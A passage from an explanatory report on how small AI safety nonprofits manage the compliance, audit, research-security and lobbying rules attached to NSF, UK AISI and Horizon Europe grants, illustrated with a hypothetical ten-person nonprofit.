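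The nonprofit needs NSF's written approval to change the project's aims or lead researcher. It can extend the project once, by up to 12 months, without asking permission if it gives NSF ten days' notice and a good reason.

NSF requires a report every year. For a one-year project, the final report and a short public summary are due within 120 days of the project's end. The nonprofit must also file a yearly form reporting the project's income, even if it earned none, and NSF can suspend payments if it doesn't. Staff have to credit NSF in media interviews, including podcasts.

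If the nonprofit passes some of the grant to a partner through a subaward, it must oversee that partner. NSF has to approve the partner by name. The nonprofit has to check the partner's accounts, past audits and ability to do the work, and monitor its spending. It doesn't need to do this for a contractor that sells an ordinary service, so paying a company to label data is much simpler than funding a university team.

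A university that gives a nonprofit a subaward must pass NSF's conditions on to it, so the nonprofit still has to keep time records and follow the rules on costs.

### The Single Audit

A US nonprofit that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a financial year needs a Single Audit, an independent audit of its accounts and its compliance with the grant rules. The threshold was $750,000 for financial years that started before 1 October 2024, according to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse's *Is my organization required to conduct a Single Audit*.

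The threshold depends on spending in one financial year, not on the size of the award:

| Federal money the invented nonprofit spends in one financial year | Total | Single Audit? |
|---|---|---|
| One project at the 15% overhead rate | $690,000 | No |
| One project at full cost | $800,000 | No, but it would have been under the old threshold |
| One project at 15%, plus the $300,000 university subaward | $990,000 | No |
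| Two projects at 15% | $1,380,000 | Yes |

The timing of spending can also determine whether a nonprofit needs an audit. If both projects ran from January to December but the nonprofit's financial year began in July, it would spend about $690,000 in each financial year and need no audit. Spending under a cost-reimbursement contract also counts towards the threshold, so a DARPA contract could push a nonprofit over it. Grants from UK AISI and the EU don't count.

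eCFR's *Audit Requirements* sets out what the auditors do. They check whether the whole organisation's financial statements are fair, then test its financial controls and a sample of transactions on its main federal programmes. For example, an auditor might choose a salary payment and ask for the signed time record behind it. A nonprofit whose research grants all come from one agency can ask that agency to approve a narrower audit covering only those grants.

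Auditors must report a problem if they question more than $25,000 in costs for one type of requirement. If a small nonprofit had no time records for three months of work by a researcher paid $137,500 a year, the auditor could question about $34,000.

After an audit finding, the nonprofit writes a plan that names the person responsible for fixing the problem and gives a completion date. If the nonprofit disagrees with the finding, it can explain why. The agency then decides what the nonprofit must do, which may include repaying the money. The Federal Audit Clearinghouse publishes the audit, so donors and future partners can read it. The next auditor checks whether the nonprofit has fixed the problem.

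Audit fees vary, but $25,000 is a reasonable assumption for a ten-person nonprofit. US rules let a nonprofit charge a grant for that grant's share of a required audit. But a nonprofit that uses the 15% overhead rate would normally have to pay for the audit out of that 15%, which already falls well short of its real overhead costs.

### Certifications and the False Claims Act

When a nonprofit accepts a federal grant, it certifies that it follows certain laws. A knowingly false certification can lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. The Congressional Research Service's *False Claims Act Enforcement Involving Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Programs* (2026) explains that the government must prove four things:

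- The nonprofit made a claim for payment.
- The claim was false.
- The nonprofit knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility.
- The falsehood was "material", meaning that it could have influenced the decision to pay.

The penalty is three times the government's losses plus $14,308 to $28,619 for each false claim. Suppose the invented nonprofit requested its $690,000 in 12 monthly payments, and a court found that all 12 requests were false and the whole award was a loss to the government. In this extreme case, the nonprofit would owe between $2.2 million and $2.4 million, more than it spends in a year. Honest mistakes and trivial breaches aren't enough for liability.

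Private individuals can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. A former employee who had seen the nonprofit's records could sue even if the agency was satisfied.

In January 2025, an executive order directed agencies to make every grantee certify that it runs no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that violate federal anti-discrimination law. Grantees must also agree that their compliance with that law is material to the government's decision to pay, according to Ropes & Gray's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Executive Order Requiring Antidiscrimination* (2026). This agreement makes cases over anti-discrimination law easier to bring, because it helps the government prove materiality, the last of the four points, in advance.

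NSF has applied a DEI certification to new and amended awards since 19 May 2025. The certification covers everything the nonprofit does, not only the work NSF pays for. For example, the government might treat a privately funded fellowship open only to women as evidence that the certification was false. A nonprofit with a programme like that should get legal advice before it accepts the award.

Supporters can argue that organisations that discriminate illegally have no right to public money, and that the certification only requires grantees to obey existing law. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely accepted this argument when it allowed enforcement of the executive order's certification to resume. But the administration has not formally defined DEI, and some judges think it interprets discrimination law more broadly than the courts have. Grantees may drop lawful programmes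 because they can't tell which ones are safe.

Other courts have blocked similar conditions. In August 2026, a judge in Rhode Island struck down the US health and housing departments' conditions because the departments had not properly explained them. The law firm Wiley's *Federal Court Vacates HHS and HUD Grant Conditions Tied to DEI* (2026) notes that the ruling protects all grantees of the two departments but leaves other agencies' conditions in place. The two departments could also reissue their conditions with better explanations. The Justice Department announced its first False Claims Act settlement related to DEI in April 2026, so grantees face some risk of a case, though probably a small one for most research nonprofits.

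SAM.gov registration may become another source of legal risk. In January 2026, the agency that runs the site proposed adding three certifications, according to Feldesman's *Proposed SAM.gov Registration Adds DEI and Immigration Certifications for Federal Grantees*. They cover illegal DEI, knowingly hiring or sheltering illegal immigrants, and activities that "threaten public safety or national security". The third could worry a nonprofit that publishes ways around an AI model's safeguards, even if the aim is to help developers fix them.

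### Checks in the UK and the EU

UK AISI checks applicants' finances much as NSF does, and it also looks for signs of fraud before it makes an award. Its published rules for the Alignment Project are much shorter than NSF's.

During the project, AISI requires the nonprofit to keep a "full audit trail" for staff time, and receipts for travel. The Alignment Project won't pay for gifts, fines or carbon offsets for project travel. If equipment could be resold when the project ends, the nonprofit must subtract its resale value from the cost. A $30,000 server worth $10,000 at the end would count as a $20,000 cost.

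Reporting requirements depend on the project's length and value. Besides holding monthly calls with the research sponsor, the nonprofit typically reports on agreed measures of progress and spending. At the end, it submits a final report on a standard template, and UK AISI may also ask for an assessment of the project's finances or impact. The calls take time, but they may be useful to the researchers.

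In Horizon Europe, the Commission normally checks only the coordinator's financial capacity, and only if the consortium requests at least €500,000. Under an ordinary grant, a partner must have an auditor certify its costs if it claims €430,000 or more from the EU. A partner with the €269,000 share estimated for KnoWare wouldn't need a certificate, and lump-sum grants don't require one. A small nonprofit that joins a European project therefore avoids most formal financial checks, although it must still satisfy the coordinator.

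### What the work costs

No survey shows how long a ten-person AI safety nonprofit spends administering a federal grant, so the hours in the table are assumptions. They are for a first one-year award of $690,000 and are valued at $83 an hour, the rate used earlier for researchers' time.

| Task | Hours | Cost | Does it grow with the award? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM.gov registration and updates | 15 | $1,245 | No |
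| NSF's financial review | 40 | $3,320 | No |
| Writing policies | 80 | $6,640 | No |
| Setting up project accounts and time records | 40 | $3,320 | No |
| Keeping and signing time records | 60 | $4,980 | Yes, with the number of staff |
| Purchasing, bookkeeping and payment requests | 80 | $6,640 | Yes, with the number of transactions |
| Project reports | 40 | $3,320 | Only slightly |
| Total | 355 | $29,465 | |

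The first four tasks take 175 hours, whatever the size of the grant. On a $100,000 award, time records, purchasing and bookkeeping might take an eighth as long, but the reports would take about the same time. The total cost would be about $19,000, or 19% of the award, compared with 4% for the larger one. A university spreads the cost of its policies and accounting system over hundreds of grants, so the cost per grant is small.

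A second grant of the same size would take only about 180 more hours to administer, or $15,000, because the nonprofit could reuse its policies and accounts. But if both grants ran in the same financial year, the nonprofit would also need a Single Audit. A $25,000 audit fee would bring the cost of administering the second grant to about $40,000, more than the first. A third grant that year would be much cheaper to administer, because one audit covers them all.

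These estimates may be too low. In 2018 the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US research institutions and federal agencies, surveyed university researchers about their federally funded projects. The researchers estimated that meeting requirements took up 44% of their time on those projects. By comparison, 355 hours is only about 7% of the research time on the example project.

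The two figures measure different things. The survey included time spent writing proposals and used lead researchers' own estimates, and lead researchers probably do more paperwork than the rest of their teams. But the gap is large enough that a cautious nonprofit might budget for twice as many hours, which would cost about $59,000, or 9% of the award.

### Are the rules worth it?

The government can't watch researchers work, so it relies on records to check that they spent its money on the project. Some nonprofits have used federal money in ways few taxpayers would support. In 2014 a congressional committee examined NEON, a nonprofit building an ecological observatory for NSF. Auditors had found that NEON spent $25,000 of its NSF management fees on a holiday party.

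NEON is a single case and doesn't show how common misuse is. The problems that NSF lists for new grantees are mostly more routine, such as late purchases, missing approvals and poor checks on partners. The rules also barely address research quality, so a nonprofit could lose money in an audit for keeping poor records even if its research was excellent.

Raising the Single Audit threshold to $1 million was sensible. It spares nonprofits with one medium-sized grant the cost of an audit, though they must still keep records that the government can inspect. The main drawback is that problems at these organisations may go unnoticed for longer.

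Under a fixed-amount award, as with an EU lump sum, the agency pays an agreed price for completed work and doesn't routinely check what the work cost. This could save the hypothetical nonprofit up to 140 hours of work on time records, purchasing and bookkeeping, worth about $11,600. But if the project went 2% over a $690,000 budget, the nonprofit would have to cover the extra $13,800, which is more than the paperwork savings. A fixed amount therefore best suits a project with predictable costs, such as running a known set of tests.

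OMB's 2026 proposal would end these awards. NSF's proposed changes to its own rules closely follow OMB's, according to EDGI's *Information Packet*.

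## Who may work on a funded project, and with which foreign partners?

Foreign citizens can generally work on NSF-funded projects, but NSF bars senior researchers who belong to certain foreign talent programmes. It also plans to ban joint work with hundreds of institutions, most of them Chinese. The EU restricts some of its funding calls to organisations from certain countries, while UK AISI's Alignment Project did not restrict applicants by nationality.

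These differences matter to AI safety nonprofits because many employ people of several nationalities, pay remote contractors abroad or host visiting fellows. Some also meet Chinese researchers to discuss the risks of advanced AI, as Yoshua Bengio has done with Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A government grant can affect all of these arrangements, including some that donors pay for.

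### What the rules try to prevent

Research security rules are meant to stop foreign governments from improperly accessing or influencing funded research. NSF's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) describes the agency's concerns, including foreign governments obtaining unpublished methods, stealing early-stage technology, and pressing honest researchers to deceive their employers and funders.

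Many of the rules rely on disclosure, because an agency can't assess a foreign tie it doesn't know about. In August 2026, Ohio State University reached a $2.1 million settlement over civil allegations that it had not told NASA and NSF that employees on their projects were affiliated with Chinese institutions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026). The reported allegations did not include stolen research, so a nonprofit could get into similar trouble for leaving a harmless collaboration off a form.

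### The US rules

| Rule | Legal basis | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of other support and foreign posts | National Security Presidential Memorandum 33; section 223 of the 2021 defence authorisation act | In force; NSF has required supporting documents since December 2025 |
| Ban on members of malign talent programmes | CHIPS and Science Act 2022, section 10632 | In force for NSF awards made after 20 May 2024 |
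| Research security training | CHIPS and Science Act, section 10634 | In force at NSF since December 2025 |
| NSF's risk review of proposals | CHIPS and Science Act; fiscal 2023 funding law | Pilot |
| NSF's ban on work with restricted institutions | NSF policy letter, July 2026 | Planned for fiscal 2027 |
| Separate NIH grant type for projects with foreign partners | NIH policy | In force since January 2026 |

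Most of NSF's rules apply to "senior/key personnel", meaning the lead researcher and others the proposal names as important to the project. They must each list their other research support and any foreign appointments. Under NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025), the nonprofit must also keep the contracts for that support and those appointments and show them to NSF on request. Money from a foreign government's talent programme counts even if it came through an intermediary and the researcher never joined the programme, according to Brown University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program Requirements*.

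Foreign talent programmes recruit scientists to work for or with another country. Roughly speaking, a programme is malign if it has links to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and offers money in return for something improper, such as unpublished research or secrecy about the arrangement. Members of malign programmes can't be key personnel on an NSF project, and lead researchers must certify every year that they have not joined one. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* notes that NSF doesn't necessarily prohibit other foreign talent programmes, though researchers may have to disclose them.

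The training is a minor burden. Key personnel must complete it in the 12 months before they submit a proposal, and NSF accepts a condensed online module that also meets the requirements of NIH and the defence, energy and agriculture departments. An hour of training for each of three researchers at the hypothetical nonprofit would cost about $250 in total.

Nonprofits are also exempt from several duties that NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* places only on universities, such as filing a yearly report on gifts and contracts worth $50,000 or more from countries of concern.

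*Getting to 'Yes'* (Zhang, 2024) describes NSF's risk review, called TRUST, which examines proposals that are close to being funded. Analysts check whether key personnel hold posts at organisations on several government lists, and whether anyone has failed to disclose an appointment or source of money. A team of NSF staff then considers whether the research could have national security uses. If the team is worried, NSF negotiates safeguards with the institution, such as more frequent reports or a promise to give up money from a particular source.

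NSF began its TRUST security reviews with quantum research in fiscal 2025 and said it might add AI later. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) reports that NSF's draft of a new grant guide would pilot TRUST in place of the agency's power to return a proposal unreviewed on security grounds. If NSF extends the reviews to AI, a nonprofit studying AI-assisted hacking could attract attention because of its subject, even if everyone on its team is American. Kelvin Droegemeier, a former White House science official, warned that applicants would probably word their proposals to avoid the extra scrutiny.

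### The planned ban on restricted institutions

In 2024 NSF argued against closing itself off from foreign researchers. In 2026 it decided that safeguards were not enough for institutions on the US government's restricted lists.

Under NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, key personnel could not work with a listed institution or its employees on NSF-funded research. During the award, key personnel also could not hold a post at a listed institution or accept research support from one, apparently even for unrelated work. A visiting fellow on leave from a listed university would still be its employee, so a nonprofit could not put that fellow on its NSF project.

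The NSF policy draws on 12 lists, according to Ohio State University. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, summarising a report in *Science*, says the ban covers nearly all Chinese research institutions. However, Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities were not on the lists in July 2026, according to 世界新聞網's Chinese-language report *美NSF新規「中國科學家幾全面禁止合作」 美學界批：百害無一利*. Nanjing University and the Beijing Institute of Technology were on them, according to Global Times' *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China*.

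NSF's letter did not give an exact start date or define "collaboration". The same Chinese-language report expected the new grant guide to settle whether the term includes joint papers and conversations at conferences. That matters a great deal to a nonprofit that organises talks between American and Chinese scientists. (The White House budget office has proposed a broader ban covering whole countries, but Congress has blocked a final rule until at least 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026).)

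### Export controls and the fundamental research exemption

US export controls can apply inside a nonprofit's office. If a researcher in Berkeley shows controlled technical information to a Chinese colleague who is not a US permanent resident, the Commerce Department generally treats this as an export to China, and the nonprofit may need a licence before the information is shared.

The Commerce Department's export regulations exempt fundamental research. They define it as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The policy goes back to a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189.

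A nonprofit can lose the exemption for fundamental research by agreeing to a restriction on publication. Suppose an AI company offers the nonprofit early access to a model but insists on the right to veto the resulting paper. The work may no longer count as fundamental research, so the nonprofit would have to check whether it involves controlled information before sharing it with foreign staff. Publication review in a defence programme can have the same effect. A nonprofit can usually let a sponsor briefly review a paper to protect patents or remove confidential information the sponsor supplied without losing the exemption.

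Foreign staff may still be legally able to do the work without the exemption, because much technical information is not controlled for most countries. But someone has to check whether the project's information is controlled, and a ten-person nonprofit would probably need a lawyer to do that.

The exemption doesn't cover information that researchers never intend to publish. This can create an export control problem for AI safety researchers, who sometimes choose not to publish a finding, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, because criminals could use it. The exemption also doesn't cover physical goods, such as advanced chips sent to a partner abroad.

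### How the EU and the UK differ

Article 22 of the Horizon Europe regulation lets the Commission limit a call to organisations from particular countries to protect the EU's strategic interests or security. The Commission can also exclude organisations based in Europe but controlled from elsewhere. It used both powers in the 2025 topic on general-purpose AI.

These limits apply to organisations, not to their staff's nationality. A French nonprofit could normally assign a Chinese employee to a restricted project, while an American nonprofit's Paris office might be ineligible even if all its staff were French. Horizon Europe's general conditions exclude organisations established in China from innovation actions, the type of grant listed for SecureAI, even as unpaid partners.

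The UK relies more on advice. Its security agencies publish guidance called Trusted Research, which encourages organisations to find out who their partners are and how they might use the results. The guidance doesn't ban particular countries. The government vets some individuals through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects to get a certificate before they apply for a visa. Citizens of the EU, the US and several other countries are exempt. A nonprofit that sponsors a researcher's visa should check whether the job requires a certificate.

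The Alignment Project was much more open than NSF. UK AISI told applicants that it did not restrict nationality and that collaborators could be individual consultants who did not work for the host organisation. The winning projects came from eight countries.

### A British contractor and a co-author in Beijing

Suppose the invented nonprofit is American and applies for the $690,000 NSF grant from the earlier example. It wants to pay a British contractor $60,000 to build experiments, and one of its key researchers plans to write a paper about the results with an unpaid co-author at Tsinghua.

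The nonprofit has to deal with disclosure first. NSF asks key personnel to list their recent co-authors, so it will learn about the Beijing connection if the two have recently published together. The researcher must also disclose any visiting post at Tsinghua or free use of its computers. The contractor needs to make disclosures and take the training only if the proposal names them as key personnel.

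NSF's proposal guide requires applicants who want to pay a foreign person or organisation to explain why that party is essential and could do the work better than an American one. For example, the contractor might have data that US researchers can't easily get. Already knowing the team is probably not enough. The nonprofit should settle this before it signs a contract, because if NSF refused the cost, the nonprofit would owe the contractor $60,000, or 12% of its reserves.

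NIH might be harder to deal with. According to Granted AI, it requires a separate type of grant for applications with foreign components so that it can track money spent abroad. A nonprofit may want to ask NIH whether one foreign contractor triggers this requirement.

Because the co-author in Beijing is unpaid, the main question is where else they work. Tsinghua may not be on the restricted lists, but a second job at a listed laboratory would make the co-author an employee of a restricted institution. The nonprofit should therefore check the person as well as the university, and repeat the check when agencies update their lists. Once NSF's ban takes effect, applicants will have to certify that they comply. Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) warns that this certification could expose them to claims under the False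 Claims Act.

If the team plans to publish its results and nobody can veto the paper, the fundamental research exemption should let it share drafts with Tsinghua. If an AI company has a veto, the nonprofit should get legal advice before it shares unpublished technical details with Tsinghua.

A co-author at a listed university would be a bigger problem. The safest option would be to write the joint paper as part of a separate donor-funded project with its own accounts and time records. NSF's letter appears to allow this if the nonprofit's researcher accepts no post or research support from the university.

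### What the restrictions cost, and what they protect

The best evidence on whether scrutiny of foreign ties harms research comes from NIH's investigations into undisclosed ties, which began in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 113,000 US scientists using publication data from 2010 to 2021. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those who had worked with partners in other countries. The gap was larger when the study took the impact of their papers into account. The pandemic may explain some of the difference, since it disrupted travel to China for longer than travel to many other places.

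Institutions may also end collaborations that the rules allow. The defence department cannot fund fundamental research done with institutions on its own restricted list, which had 130 entries in July 2026. It audited 30 universities, and the audits led to more than 80 actions to end foreign ties, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. Some of these actions were "precautionary" and involved organisations not on the list. A small nonprofit without a research security office might be even more cautious.

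Supporters of the restrictions can reply that studies of lost papers don't measure the technology the rules protected. Emil Michael, the defence department's chief technology officer, said the ties universities had cut could have exposed American research to foreign exploitation. A fixed list is also easier for a small organisation to follow than an instruction to check each Chinese laboratory's links to the army. But according to NSF, JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, found that openness in fundamental research improves national security because it helps scientists make discoveries.

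The case for restrictions is fairly weak for AI safety research that will soon be public, especially since Americans also benefit if Chinese companies make their models safer. The case is much stronger for unpublished attacks on a model's safeguards, which a hostile government could use before the developer fixes them.

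## May a grantee still lobby and criticise the government?

A nonprofit that takes a government grant can still criticise the government, and it can usually lobby if it pays for the lobbying with other money. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) cites a US survey from 2000 in which 68% of nonprofit executives wrongly thought government funding barred their organisation from lobbying.

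People are confused partly because the law tightly limits what a nonprofit can charge to a grant but is much looser about what the nonprofit does with its donations. Even when the law allows criticism, a nonprofit may keep quiet because it wants another grant.

### What a US grant can pay for

Section 200.450 of the Uniform Guidance, published on eCFR, bars nonprofits from charging a federal grant for attempts to influence federal or state legislation. This covers talking to legislators and urging the public to contact them. Nonprofits also can't charge a grant for trying to influence an election or referendum. The ban includes preparation, so if a researcher spends a week analysing a bill to help colleagues campaign against it, the grant can't pay for that week.

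Nonpartisan research reports are exempt, and so are some technical briefings that legislators request. The table shows how the rules would apply to a US charity with an NSF grant to study AI models that hide their reasoning.

| Activity | Can the grant pay? | Can donations pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing a Senate committee at its staff's request | Yes, but not for travel | Yes |
| Testifying at a scheduled hearing at the chair's written request | Yes, including travel | Yes |
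| Commenting on the merits of a proposed AI regulation | Only if this is part of the funded project | Yes |
| Asking voters to phone their senators about an AI bill | No | Yes, within limits |
| Asking voters to elect a candidate who supports the bill | No | No |

The briefing qualifies only if it is about the funded work and uses readily available information. The nonprofit also needs a record of the request, so if a committee staffer phones, it should ask them to email the request.

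The lobbying ban covers bills. For proposed regulations, the guidance rules out only attempts to influence officials "on any basis other than the merit", so a comment based on evidence should be allowed. But a grant for experiments would not normally cover writing the comment, so the nonprofit would have to use donors' money.

Individual agencies may have stricter rules. HHS, the health department, tells its grantees not to use federal money to lobby local officials either.

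Lobbying can also reduce the overhead a nonprofit recovers, because the nonprofit has to separate lobbying costs from its other overhead when it negotiates a rate. Suppose the invented nonprofit's $500,000 of overhead includes $20,000 for the time its director spends lobbying. Moving that sum from overhead to the base would cut its rate from 33.3% to about 31.6%, and the example project would recover about $10,500 less. A nonprofit also can't use grant money to pay membership fees to a group that exists mainly to lobby.

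Record-keeping for lobbying is fairly light. A nonprofit doesn't need extra time logs for staff who spend a quarter or less of their paid hours in a month on lobbying, unless it has materially misstated its costs in the past five years.

### Lobbying for the grant itself

The Byrd Amendment, a US law from 1989, bars recipients from using federal money to pay anyone to influence an agency or Congress over a particular grant, contract or cooperative agreement. Anyone seeking more than $100,000 must certify that they haven't done this and won't. eCFR's *New Restrictions on Lobbying* (1990) contains the health department's version of these rules.

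A nonprofit can use donations for this kind of lobbying, but it may have to disclose the spending. If the invented organisation paid a Washington firm $20,000 to press officials to approve its $690,000 grant, it would have to file a disclosure form. If its director lobbied them herself, it wouldn't need to report her salary, provided she had worked there for at least 130 working days in the previous year, a condition a newly founded nonprofit could overlook.

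Paying a lawyer or engineer for technical help with the proposal itself is allowed. Each violation carries a penalty of $10,000 to $100,000, before adjustment for inflation, and first offenders normally pay the minimum. Large subawards also require the certification, so the nonprofit would have to submit one to the university that pays it $300,000.

### What a US nonprofit can do with donations

US charities face limits on political work whether or not they have a grant. A 501(c)(3) organisation can't support or oppose candidates, and lobbying can't be a "substantial" part of what it does. Because that word is vague, the tax code lets charities choose a fixed spending limit instead. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable work each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a maximum of $1 million.

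The hypothetical nonprofit spends $2.0 million a year, so it could spend about $250,000 on lobbying, including up to $62,500 on appeals to the public. Few research organisations would want to spend that much.

A nonprofit that relies heavily on grants might struggle to use this allowance, because its donations would first have to cover the overhead that the grants don't.

The rules are much stricter for 501(c)(4) organisations, which can lobby without limit but can't offer donors a tax deduction. Under the law reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Exempt Organizations*, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies can't receive a federal award, grant or loan, even if it lobbies only with its own money. It can still hold a federal contract, because Congress removed contracts from the ban in 1996, according to the U.S. Code's *Exempt organizations* (2024).

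These rules may become stricter, since the changes to the Uniform Guidance that OMB (2026) proposed in May include limits on issue advocacy.

### The UK's rules and the 2016 clause

The Alignment Project won't pay for lobbying by an outside firm or the nonprofit's own staff. Its definition of lobbying is broader than the US one because it includes attempts to influence regulation and government as well as legislation. The project also won't pay for party political activity or petitions for more funding. A grantee therefore couldn't have used its award to campaign for the second round that UK AISI dropped, although it could have used donations.

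A grantee also can't use the money to help one part of government challenge another on a subject unrelated to the project. For example, a nonprofit couldn't use its alignment grant to help a local council fight a government decision about a new road.

These exclusions are milder than a clause the UK government announced in February 2016, which would have stopped grantees from using grants to influence Parliament, government or political parties. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, had campaigned against charities lobbying the government with public money. Charities and scientists objected that the clause could stop researchers from giving policy advice based on publicly funded work. The government paused it in April and replaced it that December with standards aimed at paid lobbying.

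The government's model grant agreement now lets grantees use grant money to give evidence to parliamentary committees and to answer consultations relevant to the grant. The Alignment Project's cost guidance doesn't mention these exceptions, so a nonprofit that expects to do either should ask UK AISI about them before signing.

Outside the grant, UK charities can campaign for changes in the law that further their charitable purpose, but they can't support a political party.

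### The EU's dispute over campaigning groups

Since 2024, EU politicians have argued about whether EU grants should fund lobbying of EU institutions. The dispute has centred on LIFE, an environmental programme that gives some campaign groups operating grants, which support an organisation's general work instead of one project. Some of the work plans for these grants included lobbying members of the European Parliament. Centre-right members accused the Commission of paying activists to promote its own policies. The groups replied that they had written the plans themselves, and that public money helped them compete with much richer business lobbies.

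In 2024 the European Commission told LIFE grantees to stop using the grants to lobby EU institutions, though they could still lobby with other money. In April 2025 it acknowledged that some grantees' work plans had contained inappropriate lobbying. That month the European Court of Auditors criticised the Commission for failing to disclose clearly which advocacy the EU had paid for.

This matters less to most AI safety nonprofits, because Horizon Europe pays for defined research projects. CAIRNE, for example, can be a partner in KnoWare and still lobby for European AI research, as long as the lobbying isn't part of the project's funded work. A group that hoped for an EU operating grant to campaign on AI regulation would have more reason to worry.

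### Do grantees censor themselves?

The evidence is mixed, but most of it doesn't show that government funding makes nonprofits less politically active. Chaves and colleagues tested this with two US samples. One was a 1998 national survey of 1,236 religious congregations, about 3% of which received government money for social services. After adjusting for factors such as size and community involvement, funded congregations were significantly more likely than unfunded ones to take part in four of eight political activities, including lobbying and organising demonstrations, and no less likely to take part in the other four.

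The other sample followed nonprofits in Minneapolis–St Paul, 229 in 1980 and 156 by 1994. Of those with public money in 1980, 35% lobbied over the next four years, compared with 13% of the others. After adjustments, three of the 12 estimates for the whole period showed that funding increased lobbying, and nine showed no clear effect.

One explanation is that organisations with public money lobby to get more of it. Such a nonprofit might press hard for a larger budget and say nothing about the agency's mistakes. The data can't rule this out, because they show whether organisations lobbied but not what they lobbied for. Chaves and colleagues point out that funded congregations were also more likely to organise marches, which seem less self-interested, but a congregation can organise a march without criticising its funder.

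*Fear the Government?* (2016), a meta-analysis of 38 studies, also found a slight positive link between government funding and advocacy.

*Does government funding depoliticize non-governmental organizations?* (Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire, 2016) reached a different conclusion using the EU's register of lobbying groups. Its model predicts that an organisation with no government funding would spend 36% of its budget on lobbying, and one funded entirely by government 27%. National government funding accounted for the drop, while EU funding had no significant effect. Two-thirds of the organisations with government funding still reported some lobbying.

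Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire think that fear of losing money explains the result better than self-selection, in which outspoken groups refuse government funding. Their evidence is fairly weak. They tested self-selection mainly by comparing organisations that work on different issues, but two environmental groups can have very different attitudes to public money. The register also covers only lobbying of EU institutions, and a group that a national government pays to run local services may have less reason to lobby them.

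Individual cases show pressure more clearly. In 2003, while Congress was debating the future of Head Start, a US programme for young children, a federal official wrote to warn the nonprofits running it that a campaign by their national association seemed to encourage them to break the law. The association replied that the nonprofits were free to give Congress their views if they didn't use federal money, and complained that the letter had discouraged them from speaking. Chaves and colleagues say that outright punishment is rare, but a warning like this can still deter nonprofits, especially if their managers already misunderstand the law.

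AI safety nonprofits may risk more by criticising their funder than the organisations in these studies do. A city that depends on one charity to run its homeless shelters can't easily drop it for speaking out. UK AISI had more than 800 applications for 60 awards, so it could easily replace most critics. A group with rare expertise, such as SecureBio in biological threats, would be harder to replace.

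### Researchers who campaign, and evaluators who judge their funder

Suppose the invented nonprofit is American and spends $100,000 of donations a year campaigning for a law that would make AI companies test their models for deception. It also has an NSF grant to study how often models deceive people. Doing both is legal if it keeps the costs separate, but sceptics will suspect that it designed the study to support the campaign. The nonprofit can reduce some of this suspicion by publishing its methods before it runs the experiments and releasing its data afterwards. It could also assign the research and the campaign to different people, though that is difficult with a staff of ten.

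The conflict is worse if a nonprofit evaluates the agency that funds it. Suppose the invented organisation publishes a yearly rating of how well government AI institutes test new models. It then wins an Alignment Project award of $688,000, about a third of its annual spending. If it rates UK AISI highly, readers may not believe the rating. If it rates UK AISI poorly, it may worry about its next application, even if nobody at UK AISI would hold the rating against it.

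Disclosing the grant beside the rating would help readers judge the rating but wouldn't remove the pressure on the staff. The safest choice is to stop rating UK AISI until the grant has ended and the nonprofit has no application pending. If the rating is too important to suspend, the nonprofit could ask reviewers with no UK AISI funding to write that part and give them the final say. The nonprofit could have a similar conflict when rating OpenAI, which helps pay for the Alignment Project.

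Contractors can also find it hard to criticise the agencies that pay them. FAR.AI and its partners help the EU AI Office set risk thresholds and test models, so they know a lot about how well the Office does its job, but they also have a financial reason to be polite about it. Before accepting work like this, a nonprofit should get written confirmation that it can comment publicly on the agency's policies, even if the tests must stay secret.

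### Separate accounts, separate organisations or no public money

Separate accounts are the cheapest safeguard, because a US grantee has to track each project's costs anyway. The grantee can use them to show that the grant didn't pay for lobbying. They are probably all the law requires of the invented nonprofit, which could legally spend $250,000 a year on lobbying, but they don't reduce the fear of offending a funder.

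A separate legal entity makes more sense for a group that wants to lobby beyond the charity limits. The research charity can apply for federal grants while a 501(c)(4) does the lobbying. The Center for AI Safety, a US research charity, has a sister organisation for this, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The two organisations need separate accounts, and the charity can't let its federal grant subsidise the lobbying through shared staff or rent. Running two organisations also adds legal and accounting costs, which would be noticeable for a ten-person nonprofit.

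Putting advocacy in a separate organisation may not protect the research side from political retaliation, since officials can see that the two are related. Still, some nonprofits have found it worthwhile. Chaves and colleagues describe a disability organisation that received more than $4 million from its state government and wanted to oppose the state's spending cuts, so it split into one organisation for advocacy and another to hold the state contracts.

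Some campaign groups, including Human Rights Watch and Greenpeace, refuse government funding so that nobody can accuse them of going easy on a government that pays them. The founder of a child advocacy group in Ohio gave a similar reason, saying the group wanted to be "a pure voice for children". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has applied the same idea to companies. It has said it doesn't take payment from AI developers for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them.

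Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, argues that nonprofits with too much public money risk becoming "bureaucratic arms of the state". That warning is reasonable for an organisation that gets most of its income from one agency. But private donors can also make a nonprofit cautious. An AI safety group that refuses government grants may become more reluctant to criticise the companies that made its donors rich.

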